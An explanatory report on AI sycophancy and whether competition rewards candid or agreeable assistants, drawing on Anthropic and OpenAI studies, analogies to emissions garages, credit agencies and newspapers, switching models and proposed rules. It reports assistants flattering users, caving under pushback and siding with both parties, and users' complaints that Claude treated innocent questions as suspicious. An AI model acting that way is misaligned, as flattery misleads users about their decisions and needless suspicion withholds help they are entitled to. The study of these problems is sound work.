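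One user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7's answer is candid without being harsh, and it partly takes the user's side.

The rate halved on a test that used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so the result does not show that sycophancy in everyday relationship advice fell from 25% to 12.5%. Choosing these conversations may also have favoured the new model, since its predecessors had failed on them. Anthropic changed much else between the two models and says it cannot tell how much the new data contributed. Sycophancy fell across the other guidance subjects too. Claude may have applied what it learned about relationships more widely, or some other change may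 have made it franker.

A broader test found less progress. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), expert testers whom Anthropic asked to look for faults reported that Opus 4.7 was prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". Its sycophancy scores on Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, were similar to those of earlier Claude and OpenAI models but noticeably better than those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Users who wanted more agreement could therefore probably have found it in a rival model.

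In all of these studies, Anthropic was reporting on its own product, Claude, mostly with its own models as judges. It has an interest in good findings, and outsiders cannot check the findings against the private conversations. But it also published unflattering ones, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues released their classification prompts so that other companies could make the same measurements.

### What candour cost Anthropic

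No published retention, rating or sales figures appear to isolate the effect of the retraining. The guidance study does not report whether users rated the franker advice lower, came back less often or moved to another provider.

Anthropic could answer part of this question by extending the monthly thumbs-up rates that Sharma, McCain and colleagues published. Those rates rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, but the series ends five months before Opus 4.7 appeared. Newer rates for relationship advice alone would show whether approval fell when Claude became franker, though they would have the usual problems of thumbs data.

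The best evidence that users can dislike candour comes from an earlier decision. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that it had trained Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to push back, and that in testing this could feel excessive to users. It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. When Anthropic gave the models older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Opus 4.5 still did very well on other tests of sycophancy, so Anthropic seems to have given up some firmness in difficult conversations for a more agreeable manner. It did not say that Haiku's pushback had caused anyone to leave.

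Sales figures are too broad to show an effect of candour. Rijo (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at about 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier, in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. But about 80% of its business comes from companies, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, and relationship advice accounted for only about 0.7% of the conversations in the guidance study. Even a strong reaction from people seeking such advice would barely affect revenue. The slower third-quarter growth that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* is therefore weak evidence about candour.

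According to Momentic, Claude's share of web visits was higher in October than in April. That makes a mass departure of users unlikely, but new users could easily have offset a small one.

Usage figures from around the release would be hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes weeks of complaints that Claude had become less accurate and worse at complex engineering. Anthropic later identified three faults, including a lower default reasoning effort in its coding tool, and said it had fixed them all by 20 April. Anyone who left that month could have been reacting to these problems.

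Individual users disagreed about whether Claude had become too agreeable or too argumentative. Favilli, in *Opus 4.7*, found the new model too sycophantic and wrote that many people had moved from ChatGPT to Claude because Claude would challenge a bad idea. Cohen, in *User Frustration Grows Over Claude AI's Increasingly Confrontational Behavior*, objected more to stubbornness than to candour, complaining that Opus 4.7 and later models quibbled over irrelevant points and would not concede even when proven wrong.

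Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, came closer to describing a possible switch. Grush had already considered leaving for Gemini because it was better value, and now found that Claude often misread innocent questions as nefarious or controversial. Suspicion may annoy people as much as disagreement does, but it is a different complaint. These accounts show that a company can irritate users by making its assistant too compliant or too combative, but they don't show how many users leave for either reason.

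Even if franker advice did reduce use, users might not be worse off. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Someone who takes Claude's advice and makes up with a partner may use Claude less because they have less to ask about.

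## Other markets in which the honest adviser can lose the customer

AI companies have not published the figures that would show whether candour sends users to rivals, but economists have studied similar problems in older markets. A garage that fails a car at inspection, an agency that gives a bond a poor rating and a newspaper that contradicts its readers all risk losing business to a more agreeable competitor. How closely these cases resemble AI assistants depends on who pays for the advice, who suffers when it is bad, and whether the customer finds out.

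| Market | Who pays | Who suffers from bad advice | Does the customer find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The car's owner | Everyone who breathes the exhaust | Rarely, and has little reason to care |
| Credit ratings | The company selling the bond | Investors who trust the rating | The seller may know all along; investors learn if the bond defaults, perhaps years later |
| News | Readers and advertisers | Readers, and people their decisions affect | Sometimes, if events settle the matter |
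| AI assistants | Users, employers or advertisers | Users, and people their decisions affect | Sometimes: a courier bill is clear, but a lost friendship has many possible causes |

### Garages that pass cars that should fail

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period economists studied, so garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should fail. This is illegal, and in 2010 the state revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended 109. But a satisfied owner may come back for repairs, which one estimate put at over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee.

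*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests that 11,423 garages and other facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. If a garage failed a car, the owner was 11% less likely to return the following year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means each rival turned about one failure in 100 into a pass. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

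Leniency is the most likely explanation for why garages with more competitors nearby pass more cars, although there could be innocent reasons, such as better mechanics. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had no significant effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. It raised the pass rate of cars from before 2001, but not of newer ones, for which the rules made it harder to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer.

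Garages in their first year responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established garages did. A new AI company trying to win users from ChatGPT may be similarly tempted, though it can also cut its price, which the garages could not.

Customers in the emissions-testing market got what they wanted, and other people were harmed. The man with the dog-food plan wants to hear that it is ready, but he also wants to keep his $60,000. An agreeable assistant may therefore give him a reason to leave, whereas a lenient garage gives its customers none. A quarrel is more like the emissions test, because if an assistant wrongly tells a user that a friend is to blame, the friend is also harmed but has no say in which assistant the user chooses.

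### Agencies that rate their customers' bonds

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The company selling the bond, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating, and investors use it free of charge. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a model of what happens when agencies compete for issuers:

1. An agency sets its fee, studies a bond and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad.
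2. The agency shows the issuer the rating it proposes to give.
3. The issuer pays only if it wants the agency to publish that rating. It can also approach a second agency.
4. Investors decide what to pay for the bond. Some understand the conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value.
5. If a highly rated bond defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

A second agency can give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest agency mistakenly gives a bad bond a good rating 20% of the time. If two agencies err independently, the chance that at least one gives the bond a good rating is 36%, and the issuer can leave the other rating unpublished. In the model, a market is often less efficient with two agencies than with one. Ratings inflation is also worse in booms, when more investors are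 trusting and agencies are less likely to suffer for their mistakes.

Bolton and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier model, in which competition reduced overselling by banks that advised investors about the banks' own products. Like those investors, an AI assistant's user chooses the adviser and bears much of the loss from bad advice. The ratings model's conclusion about competition therefore applies less directly to AI than it might seem to.

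Evidence from real ratings is mixed. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the growth of Fitch, which challenged S&P and Moody's. Between 1997 and 2007, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth to about a third. Where Fitch gained share, its rivals' ratings rose and became less informative. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe, but when Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

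But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Competition has also improved ratings in at least one market. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market*, cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies got better after a newcomer challenged a monopoly. Those ratings were mainly for people buying life insurance.

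### How S&P lost a market and partly regained it

Baghai and Becker's own study concerns a more sudden change. In July 2011, S&P gave a preliminary AAA rating, its highest, to some bonds backed by commercial mortgages. The bonds had a 14.5% cushion against losses, although S&P's published criteria described 19% as the level for a typical pool of loans. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) from the SEC, the American securities regulator, investors questioned the thin cushion and S&P withdrew its ratings. This delayed the sale and angered both issuers and investors. Nobody hired S&P to rate that type of bond for more than a year.

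S&P then published new criteria with a target cushion of about 20%, supported by an article suggesting that losses had averaged about 20% in conditions like the Great Depression. The employee who did the research had first estimated losses of about 29.5%, and complained privately that the article had become a "sales pitch". Despite the higher target, market participants described the new criteria as lenient.

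Before the incident, S&P's ratings for bonds of this type were identical to those of Moody's and Fitch whenever they rated the same bonds. Baghai and Becker found that after S&P returned, its ratings were 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from AA to AA−. The difference appeared in large deals and those from major issuers, which were worth the most to S&P. The agency recovered part of its lost share, though it may also have cut its fees or offered better terms. It later paid more than $58 million to settle SEC charges over this and related conduct, without admitting or denying the findings about the new criteria (SEC, 2015).

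The episode suggests that customers can both punish and reward leniency within a couple of years. Investors noticed the problem and objected because they could compare 14.5% with 19%. A difference of a tenth of a notch is much harder to see. ChatGPT's users likewise objected within days when it called them geniuses, but many probably wouldn't notice if an assistant left out one counterargument in five.

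### Newspapers and their readers' beliefs

Economists have two main explanations for why newspapers slant the news toward their readers' beliefs, and they lead to different predictions about AI.

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume in *The Market for News* that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. If readers share a belief, competing newspapers all slant toward it, and competition only makes them cheaper. If readers disagree, newspapers divide the readers between them and slant toward opposite extremes. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006) compares these newspapers to sellers who move to opposite ends of a beach to avoid competing on price. Someone who reads every newspaper can still get an unbiased view, but competition tends to polarise people who read only one.

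Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same story for all its readers, an AI assistant can take a different position with each user. In Naveed and Fain's test, the default GPT-5.4-mini agreed with both people in about a quarter of the disputes.

Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* describes work by Gentzkow and Shapiro, who assume instead that readers want accuracy but can't tell which newspapers are accurate. Readers reasonably doubt a newspaper that contradicts their beliefs, so even a newspaper that cares about its reputation has a reason to tell them what they expect.

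The same reasoning applies to the man with the dog-food plan. Suppose he is 80% sure that the plan is good, and thinks an assistant is equally likely to be an expert, which judges plans correctly 90% of the time, or useless, which is right half the time. By the rules of probability, his trust should change as follows:

| What the assistant says | Chance it is an expert, before he launches | Chance it is an expert, after the plan fails |
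|---|---|---|
| The plan is ready | 60% | 17% |
| The plan is not ready | 34% | 64% |

For example, suppose a user is right to be 80% sure that his plan will work, and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be an expert or useless. An expert would reject the plan 26% of the time and a useless assistant 50% of the time, so a rejection lowers the chance that the assistant is an expert from 50% to 26/76, or 34%. He loses trust in the candid assistant even though he isn't vain and only wants good advice. If the plan then fails, he should trust the assistant more than he did at the start.

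In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, slant shrinks when readers later learn the truth, and competition can help by exposing errors. If people enjoy agreement for its own sake, learning the truth reduces slant much less. The experiments on AI users support both explanations. People considered assistants that shared their opinions more competent, which is consistent with wanting accuracy, but many also chose an agreeable chatbot because it made them feel understood. A company could win back users who want accuracy by showing that its assistant's objections turn out to be right, but users who want to feel understood may know this and still prefer the agreeable assistant.

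### Two assistants and two reasons to leave

A simple model shows when the discovery of bad advice can outweigh the appeal of agreement. Suppose there is one candid assistant and one agreeable one, and everybody uses one of them. Each month a share $c$ of the candid assistant's users leave for the agreeable one because they dislike its objections. A share $a$ of the agreeable assistant's users move the other way after bad advice. If the candid assistant has a share $s_t$ of all users this month, next month it has

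$$s_{t+1}=(1-c)\,s_t+a\,(1-s_t).$$

The shares settle when equal numbers move in each direction, so that $cs=a(1-s)$. The candid assistant's long-run share is therefore

$$s=\frac{a}{a+c}.$$

| Leave the candid assistant each month ($c$) | Leave the agreeable assistant each month ($a$) | Candid assistant's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 4% | 2% | 33% |
| 4% | 4% | 50% |
| 4% | 6% | 60% |

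A candid assistant can therefore keep a third of the market even if its users leave twice as fast as its rival's. But its maker may want more, and could expect half the market by making the assistant agreeable too, if the two products were otherwise alike. When $a$ is 6%, the incentive reverses, because the candid company would lose users by copying its rival and the agreeable one would gain users by becoming candid. In this model, competition favours agreement when $c$ is larger than $a$, and candour when $a$ is larger.

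Nobody has measured either rate, and they can't be worked out from ChatGPT's market shares. The rates probably also vary by subject. People showed no preference for extra flattery in the 30 economic decisions, but most preferred the agreeable chatbot for personal problems. The model also assumes that all users are alike, but the fifth or more who preferred a challenging chatbot might stay with a candid assistant for years.

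### When errors surface slowly or never

Users leave over bad advice only if they discover it and blame the assistant. Suppose that 20% of the agreeable assistant's users receive seriously bad advice each month, and that a third of those who realise the advice was bad leave. If 90% realise it, $a$ is 6% and the candid assistant ends up with 60% of users. If only 30% do, $a$ is 2% and the candid assistant ends up with a third, even though the agreeable assistant's advice is just as bad.

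Delay in discovering errors hurts the candid assistant even if users eventually discover every one. Suppose $c$ is 4% and $a$ is 6%, but nobody discovers an error until they have used the agreeable assistant for a year. Users stay with the candid assistant for an average of $1/0.04$, or 25 months. They stay with the agreeable one for 12 months plus an average of $1/0.06$, or about 17 more. The candid assistant's long-run share is now $25/(25+29)$, or about 47%, so its maker would do better to copy its rival.

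The first year would look even worse. If each assistant began with half the users, all of them new, the candid one would lose 4% of its users every month and gain none, leaving it with 31% of the market after a year. A company that judged candour by a test lasting weeks, or even months, would see only the losses.

Honest advice about arithmetic should therefore survive competition better than honest advice about relationships. The man can soon check the advice he got against a courier bill, but someone whose friendship ends after a flattering chat may never link the loss to the chat, or may decide that the assistant was right about the friend.

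### When people use several assistants

An annoyed user who asks ten questions a week might take the two personal ones to an agreeable assistant and keep asking the candid one the other eight. The company behind the candid assistant keeps its subscriber and loses little money, but it loses the conversations in which the assistant's objections might have helped most.

People who take the same question to both assistants could be better or worse off, depending on what they do with the answers. Suppose the candid assistant wrongly approves 10% of bad plans and the agreeable one approves 60%, and that their errors are independent:

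| How the user decides | Bad plans that go ahead |
|---|---|
| Asks only the candid assistant | 10% |
| Asks only the agreeable assistant | 60% |
| Acts only if both approve | 6% |
| Acts if either approves | 64% |

The last user behaves like an issuer shopping for a rating, and would be safer consulting only the candid assistant. Even if every assistant were honest, this user would not be fully protected, because each additional assistant could approve a bad plan by mistake. The user who waits for both assistants to approve would act on fewer bad plans, but would also turn down more good ones.

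Comparing answers can also speed up discovery. If one assistant mentions the courier and the other doesn't, the man learns at once that the second left something out, which raises $a$. This benefit is probably limited for now, since most American users regularly open only one chatbot app.

### When an employer chooses

In many workplaces, the employer chooses and pays for the assistant. An employee who dislikes its objections can complain or consult a personal assistant, but usually can't cancel the contract. The employer also bears the cost of mistakes and can compare results across many staff. If the man were a product manager and the $60,000 belonged to his company, his manager would probably want an assistant that mentioned the courier.

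A business customer favours candour only if it measures the quality of decisions. Suppose employers review their contracts once a year, and each year 10% of those using the candid assistant switch to the agreeable one because staff complain, while 30% switch the other way because of costly errors. The candid assistant's long-run share is then 75%. If employers judge assistants mainly by how much staff use and enjoy them, the percentages could be reversed, and the candid assistant's share would be 25%.

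To have a strong reason to want honest advice, a sophisticated customer must also bear the losses from bad advice. Bond issuers were sophisticated business customers, but they sought lenient ratings because investors would suffer the losses. A shop that buys an assistant to advise its customers is in a similar position, because it profits when the assistant tells a shopper that an expensive coat looks wonderful. A company that buys a tool to check its own accounts has much more reason to want objections.

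Many companies also build products on models that other companies make, so users never choose the model. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) analyze a mathematical version of this market, in which platforms pick models to win market share and users pick the platform whose output they prefer. They show that a wider choice of models can lower average user welfare. In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users with different models, and average welfare is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and welfare falls to 0.84, because the new model has broad appeal but serves one group less well.

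The fall is small, and the example shows only that such a loss is possible. The definition of welfare matters more here, because Wei and colleagues measure it by how much users prefer what they receive. If users prefer flattery, a platform that flatters them more would count as improving their welfare, even if they made worse decisions.

### How competition could make biased assistants honest

There is also a serious case that competition can protect users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that people can sometimes do almost as well with several biased AI providers as with one that shares their aims perfectly. The providers must be biased in different directions. More precisely, the user's *utility*, a score for how good each outcome is, must be close to a weighted mix of the providers' utilities:

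$$u(x,y)\approx\sum_i w_i\,U_i(x,y)+k,$$

where $x$ is what the user does, $y$ is the true state of the world, $U_i$ is provider $i$'s utility, $k$ is a constant and no weight $w_i$ is negative.

Collina and colleagues give the example of medical assistants from rival drug companies. The following figures are invented. Half of a doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 10 points to a patient and the wrong one 6. Each company's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 8 points if the doctor prescribes its drug or minus 8 if the doctor prescribes its rival's. These biases cancel out, so the average of the two companies' utilities equals the patient's benefit.

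| Assistant the doctor uses | Average benefit to patients | Company A's utility | Company B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends drug B | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Recommends the right drug | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the doctor uses company B's biased assistant, company A can raise its own utility from 0 to 10 by offering an honest one, which the doctor will prefer to any biased one. The general proof works the same way. If the user is doing worse than an ideal assistant would allow, some weighted average of the providers' utilities is lower than it could be. At least one provider must therefore gain by offering the ideal assistant and winning the user.

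This version of the theorem covers a user who evaluates every assistant and then commits to the one that gives the best expected results. It fits an employer that signs a contract after a trial better than it fits someone choosing an app. Other versions cover users who consult every assistant before each decision, but they need stronger assumptions about what users can learn from the conversations.

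Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of biased models can match a person's views. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then repeated this with up to 100 rewordings of its instructions. A weighted mix of the reworded versions came closer to the original judgements than any single version did. Mixes of different language models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than individual models did. These results support the idea that models' errors partly cancel out, though the experiments tested stated judgements and not what companies want.

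### Personalised assistants

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different aims. It distinguishes providers that can tailor an assistant to each user, for example with memories of earlier conversations, from those that must offer everyone the same model.

With personalised assistants, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information all providers share. This requires that each provider's interest in one user be separable from its interest in the others, and that each user's utility be close to a weighted mix of the providers' interests in that user. Providers then compete for each user separately, so the result still holds for existing users when new users with unusual aims join.

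The same conditions are not enough when a provider offers everyone a single model. A provider might withhold information that would help one user because it dislikes what another user would do with it. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the providers reveal almost nothing useful and none would gain by changing its strategy alone. They also give stricter conditions under which a shared model would serve everyone well, but found these harder to satisfy in survey data.

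### Where a taste for agreement breaks the theory

These results depend on users choosing the assistant that leads to the best outcomes. In the drug example, company A gains from honesty only because the doctor can recognise it. If the doctor chose the assistant that most often agreed with the first diagnosis, an honest assistant would attract no users and company A would have no reason to offer it. A longer trial would help if it lasted until patients recovered or got worse, but not if the doctor preferred an assistant that agreed.

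The biases must also point in different directions. One drug company's preference for its own product can cancel another's, but if every provider gains when users feel validated, no weighted mix will remove that bias. All 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This looks more like the newspapers that all slant toward a common belief than like rival drug companies, though it does not establish what the models' makers want.

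If users value agreement for its own sake, the theorems can still hold, but the ideal assistant would then balance useful advice against pleasant agreement in whatever proportion the user preferred. By the theory's standard, someone who would rather be praised than warned about a courier would be well served by praise, as would a driver by a garage that passes a polluting car.

Personalisation makes this ambiguity more important. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could notice that the man tends to forget delivery costs, and raise them before he asks. It could also notice that he stops replying when it mentions them, and leave them out. Competition would encourage the first use of memory if he chose between assistants by how his plans turned out, and the second if he chose by how the conversations felt.

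## Proposals for honesty rules that bind all providers

When people choose an assistant by how its conversations feel, a company that makes its assistant more candid risks losing users to a company that doesn't. A rule that binds every provider could remove that risk, because users who disliked one assistant's objections would get similar objections from the others. AI companies have published their own rules against flattery, and governments have begun to make demands, but most of these rules and demands lack either a clear test or a penalty.

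### Why a company might want its rivals bound

The argument for a common rule has four steps:

1. Many users prefer agreement, so a provider that makes its assistant more candid loses some of them to more agreeable rivals.
2. Each provider therefore has a reason to soften its assistant, even if it would rather not.
3. A minimum standard for everyone removes the more agreeable rivals.
4. Candour then costs a provider few users, so it can afford to be candid.

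In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) concludes from experiments that companies must choose between engaging chatbots and healthier ones. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls flattery a design decision that companies make for profit, and fears that governments will fail to regulate AI, as they failed to regulate social media.

Suppose two companies share 100 users, each worth one point, and split them equally if their assistants are alike. If only one assistant is candid, its maker keeps 33 users, as in one case of the two-assistant model. Candour also earns a company 5 points by sparing it lawsuits and scandals. (These figures are invented.)

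| Points for a company whose assistant is | If its rival is candid | If its rival is agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 55 | 38 |
| Agreeable | 67 | 50 |

Each company gains 12 points by being agreeable, whatever its rival does. So both choose to be agreeable and end up with 50 points each, although they would have 55 each if both were candid. A fine of more than 12 points would make candour the better choice. If inspectors caught only a quarter of violations, the fine would have to exceed 48 points.

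Without the 5 points, the companies would earn 50 each whether both were candid or both agreeable, so they would have no reason to ask for a rule. Their users might still benefit from one.

The argument fails if candour drives away few users. If the lone candid company in the example lost 4 users instead of 17, it would gain more from candour than it lost, and no rule would be needed. This is a real possibility, since no one has measured how many people leave a candid assistant for an agreeable one.

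A rule might also cover only some of the ways to please people. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes a May update that made ChatGPT's default model more accurate and more personalised, and suggests that this could increase people's reliance on it. Neither change requires flattery, so a company barred from flattering its users could still compete on memory or warmth. The rule might then reduce overreliance without reducing dependence.

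Finally, a rule that made weak assistants argue with people who knew better would do harm across the whole market.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 11 April 2025 has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under that section, the facts in an answer should not change with the way a user phrases the question. When users ask for criticism, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI also rules out white lies. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes counts as lying too, so an assistant that noticed the courier problem and kept quiet about it would break that rule.

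Two weeks after the date on this version, OpenAI finished rolling out HH, the update whose replies called users geniuses. The company had a written rule against flattery but no pre-release test for it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that by late July OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target and includes avoiding sycophancy among the defaults that users and developers can override, though they must give an explicit instruction to override truthfulness. Within OpenAI's usage policies, a developer could therefore build a companion app that takes its users' side.

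OpenAI is stricter about emotional dependence. In October 2025, it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has the highest level of authority, so developers and users can't override it.

OpenAI has also said that it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It added the section containing this commitment in September 2025. The next month, ChatGPT's managers were working towards a goal of 5% more daily users. This business goal is compatible with the commitment, which concerns the model's replies. But OpenAI decides which time on site is beneficial, and outsiders can't see whether a growth target influences its choice between two versions of a model.

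In March 2026, OpenAI published scores for how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), has 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply complies if its median grade is at least 6. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. Some improvement was likely even without better training, because OpenAI judged older models by rules it had written after building them.

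These scores are weak evidence about flattery. They cover everything in the document, including whether a model answers in a single haiku when told to, with fewer than three prompts for each point. The prompts are short, simple conversations, whereas assistants often give way after a user has pushed back several times. OpenAI wrote the rules and the prompts, and used its own model to do the grading. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that significant gaps remain between models' behavior and their developers' published rules.

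Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should avoid being sycophantic, or encouraging excessive engagement or reliance, "if this isn't in the person's genuine interest". Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic also warns Claude against paternalism and moralising, and lets businesses that build on Claude adjust its default behaviour within Anthropic's usage policies.

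Anthropic's standard separates harmless from harmful dependence, which a count of visits cannot do. But to test it, an auditor would have to ask people later whether they approved of how they had used Claude, and their answers might be misleading. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, a critique of Claude's constitution, argues that flattery changes the user. If it does, someone who has enjoyed a year of praise may well approve of it when the auditor asks.

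### The attorneys general's letter

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, can sue companies on the public's behalf. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). On 9 December, 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to the same companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* lists signatories from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but none from California, where 11 of the 13 companies have addresses.

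The letter defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. It calls an output "delusional" if it is false or likely to mislead, which includes making a chatbot seem human. This definition applies equally to mistaken objections from a candid assistant and mistaken praise from a sycophantic one.

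The attorneys general argue that the companies may already be breaking state laws. These laws require companies to warn users of risks and to protect children's privacy online, and forbid defective products and unfair or deceptive practices. Of the letter's 16 demands, these matter most for candour:

- Companies should test models for harmful sycophancy before release and commit to publishing the results.
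- They should submit models to independent audits that regulators can review, and let outside researchers publish findings without permission.
- They should keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue, and judge staff partly on safety.
- They should train the people who rate replies to recognise sycophancy.
- They should show a permanent warning beside the box where users type, and notify users who have received harmful outputs.
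- They should recall a model if they can't stop dangerous outputs.

Training the raters would probably help, since crowd workers sometimes preferred a well-written falsehood to the truth. The permanent warning looks less useful, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that a similar banner made people like a flattering chatbot less without clearly reducing its influence. OpenAI's withdrawal of HH shows that a company can recall a model within days, but the flattery in that case was blatant.

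The attorneys general's demand for testing has a larger gap. They ask for "reasonable and appropriate" tests but set no passing score, so a company could publish a poor result and release the model anyway.

Many of the demands closely follow a list that Georgetown Law (2025) published five weeks earlier. Georgetown Law also called for executive pay that doesn't reward retention gained through flattery, and for experiments on whether a longer memory makes an assistant more sycophantic. It said companies were unlikely to adopt such measures on their own because the measures might conflict with how they make money.

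The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* explains that joint letters of this kind have no legal force, though they can help prepare for lawsuits. OpenAI published compliance scores about two months after the deadline, which partly meets the demand for published tests. But the company had released an early set of test prompts the year before, so it may have been planning to publish scores anyway.

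Storyboard18 (2025) reported that President Trump planned an executive order to limit states' ability to regulate AI. He signed it on 11 December, two days after the date of the letter. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the attorneys general were relying mainly on general product and consumer laws.

### Laws on chatbots and manipulation

The letter also cites two state laws that protect children online, but not adults. Maryland forbids companies from encouraging children to act against their own best interests, and Vermont gives online businesses a duty of care towards them.

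California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

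The Californian law doesn't require chatbots to disagree with users. An earlier draft would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also relies partly on reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. A banner with that message had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

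Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers anyone who supplies AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a company could argue that flattery an assistant learned in training isn't purposefully manipulative, or that losing a friend after bad advice isn't significant harm.

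In December 2025, China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. Under the draft, companies could not design these services with the goal of replacing users' social lives or fostering dependence, and had to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The two-hour rule would not stop a chatbot from agreeing with everything a user said.

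### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How anyone would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | The company that writes it | The company's own tests | The company can relax it if users complain |
| Shared test with published scores | Companies that take part | The same prompts for every assistant | Companies can train models to pass |
| Audit | Companies that a law or contract covers | Inspectors see conversations, training rewards and release decisions | Inspectors need access and an agreed standard |
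| Limit on training for return rates | Companies that a law covers | Inspectors examine training and release records | Other measures of approval can take their place |
| Liability | Any company that users can sue | A court examines the advice after harm | Harm that nobody notices never reaches court |
| Consumer-protection law | Companies selling to the public | Officials compare a company's claims with its product | A company can avoid making claims |

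A company that follows a voluntary code can still lose users to a rival with a weaker code or none. A shared test for flattery could help even without fines. An employer choosing an assistant for its staff could compare scores, and a company whose users complained about its assistant's candour could show that its rival became popular by flattering people.

Once a score carries a penalty, the test's mistakes matter much more. In the example with two companies, let $d$ be the chance that the test fails an agreeable assistant, $e$ the chance that it wrongly fails a candid one, and $F$ the fine. Candour pays only if

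$$(d-e)\,F>12.$$

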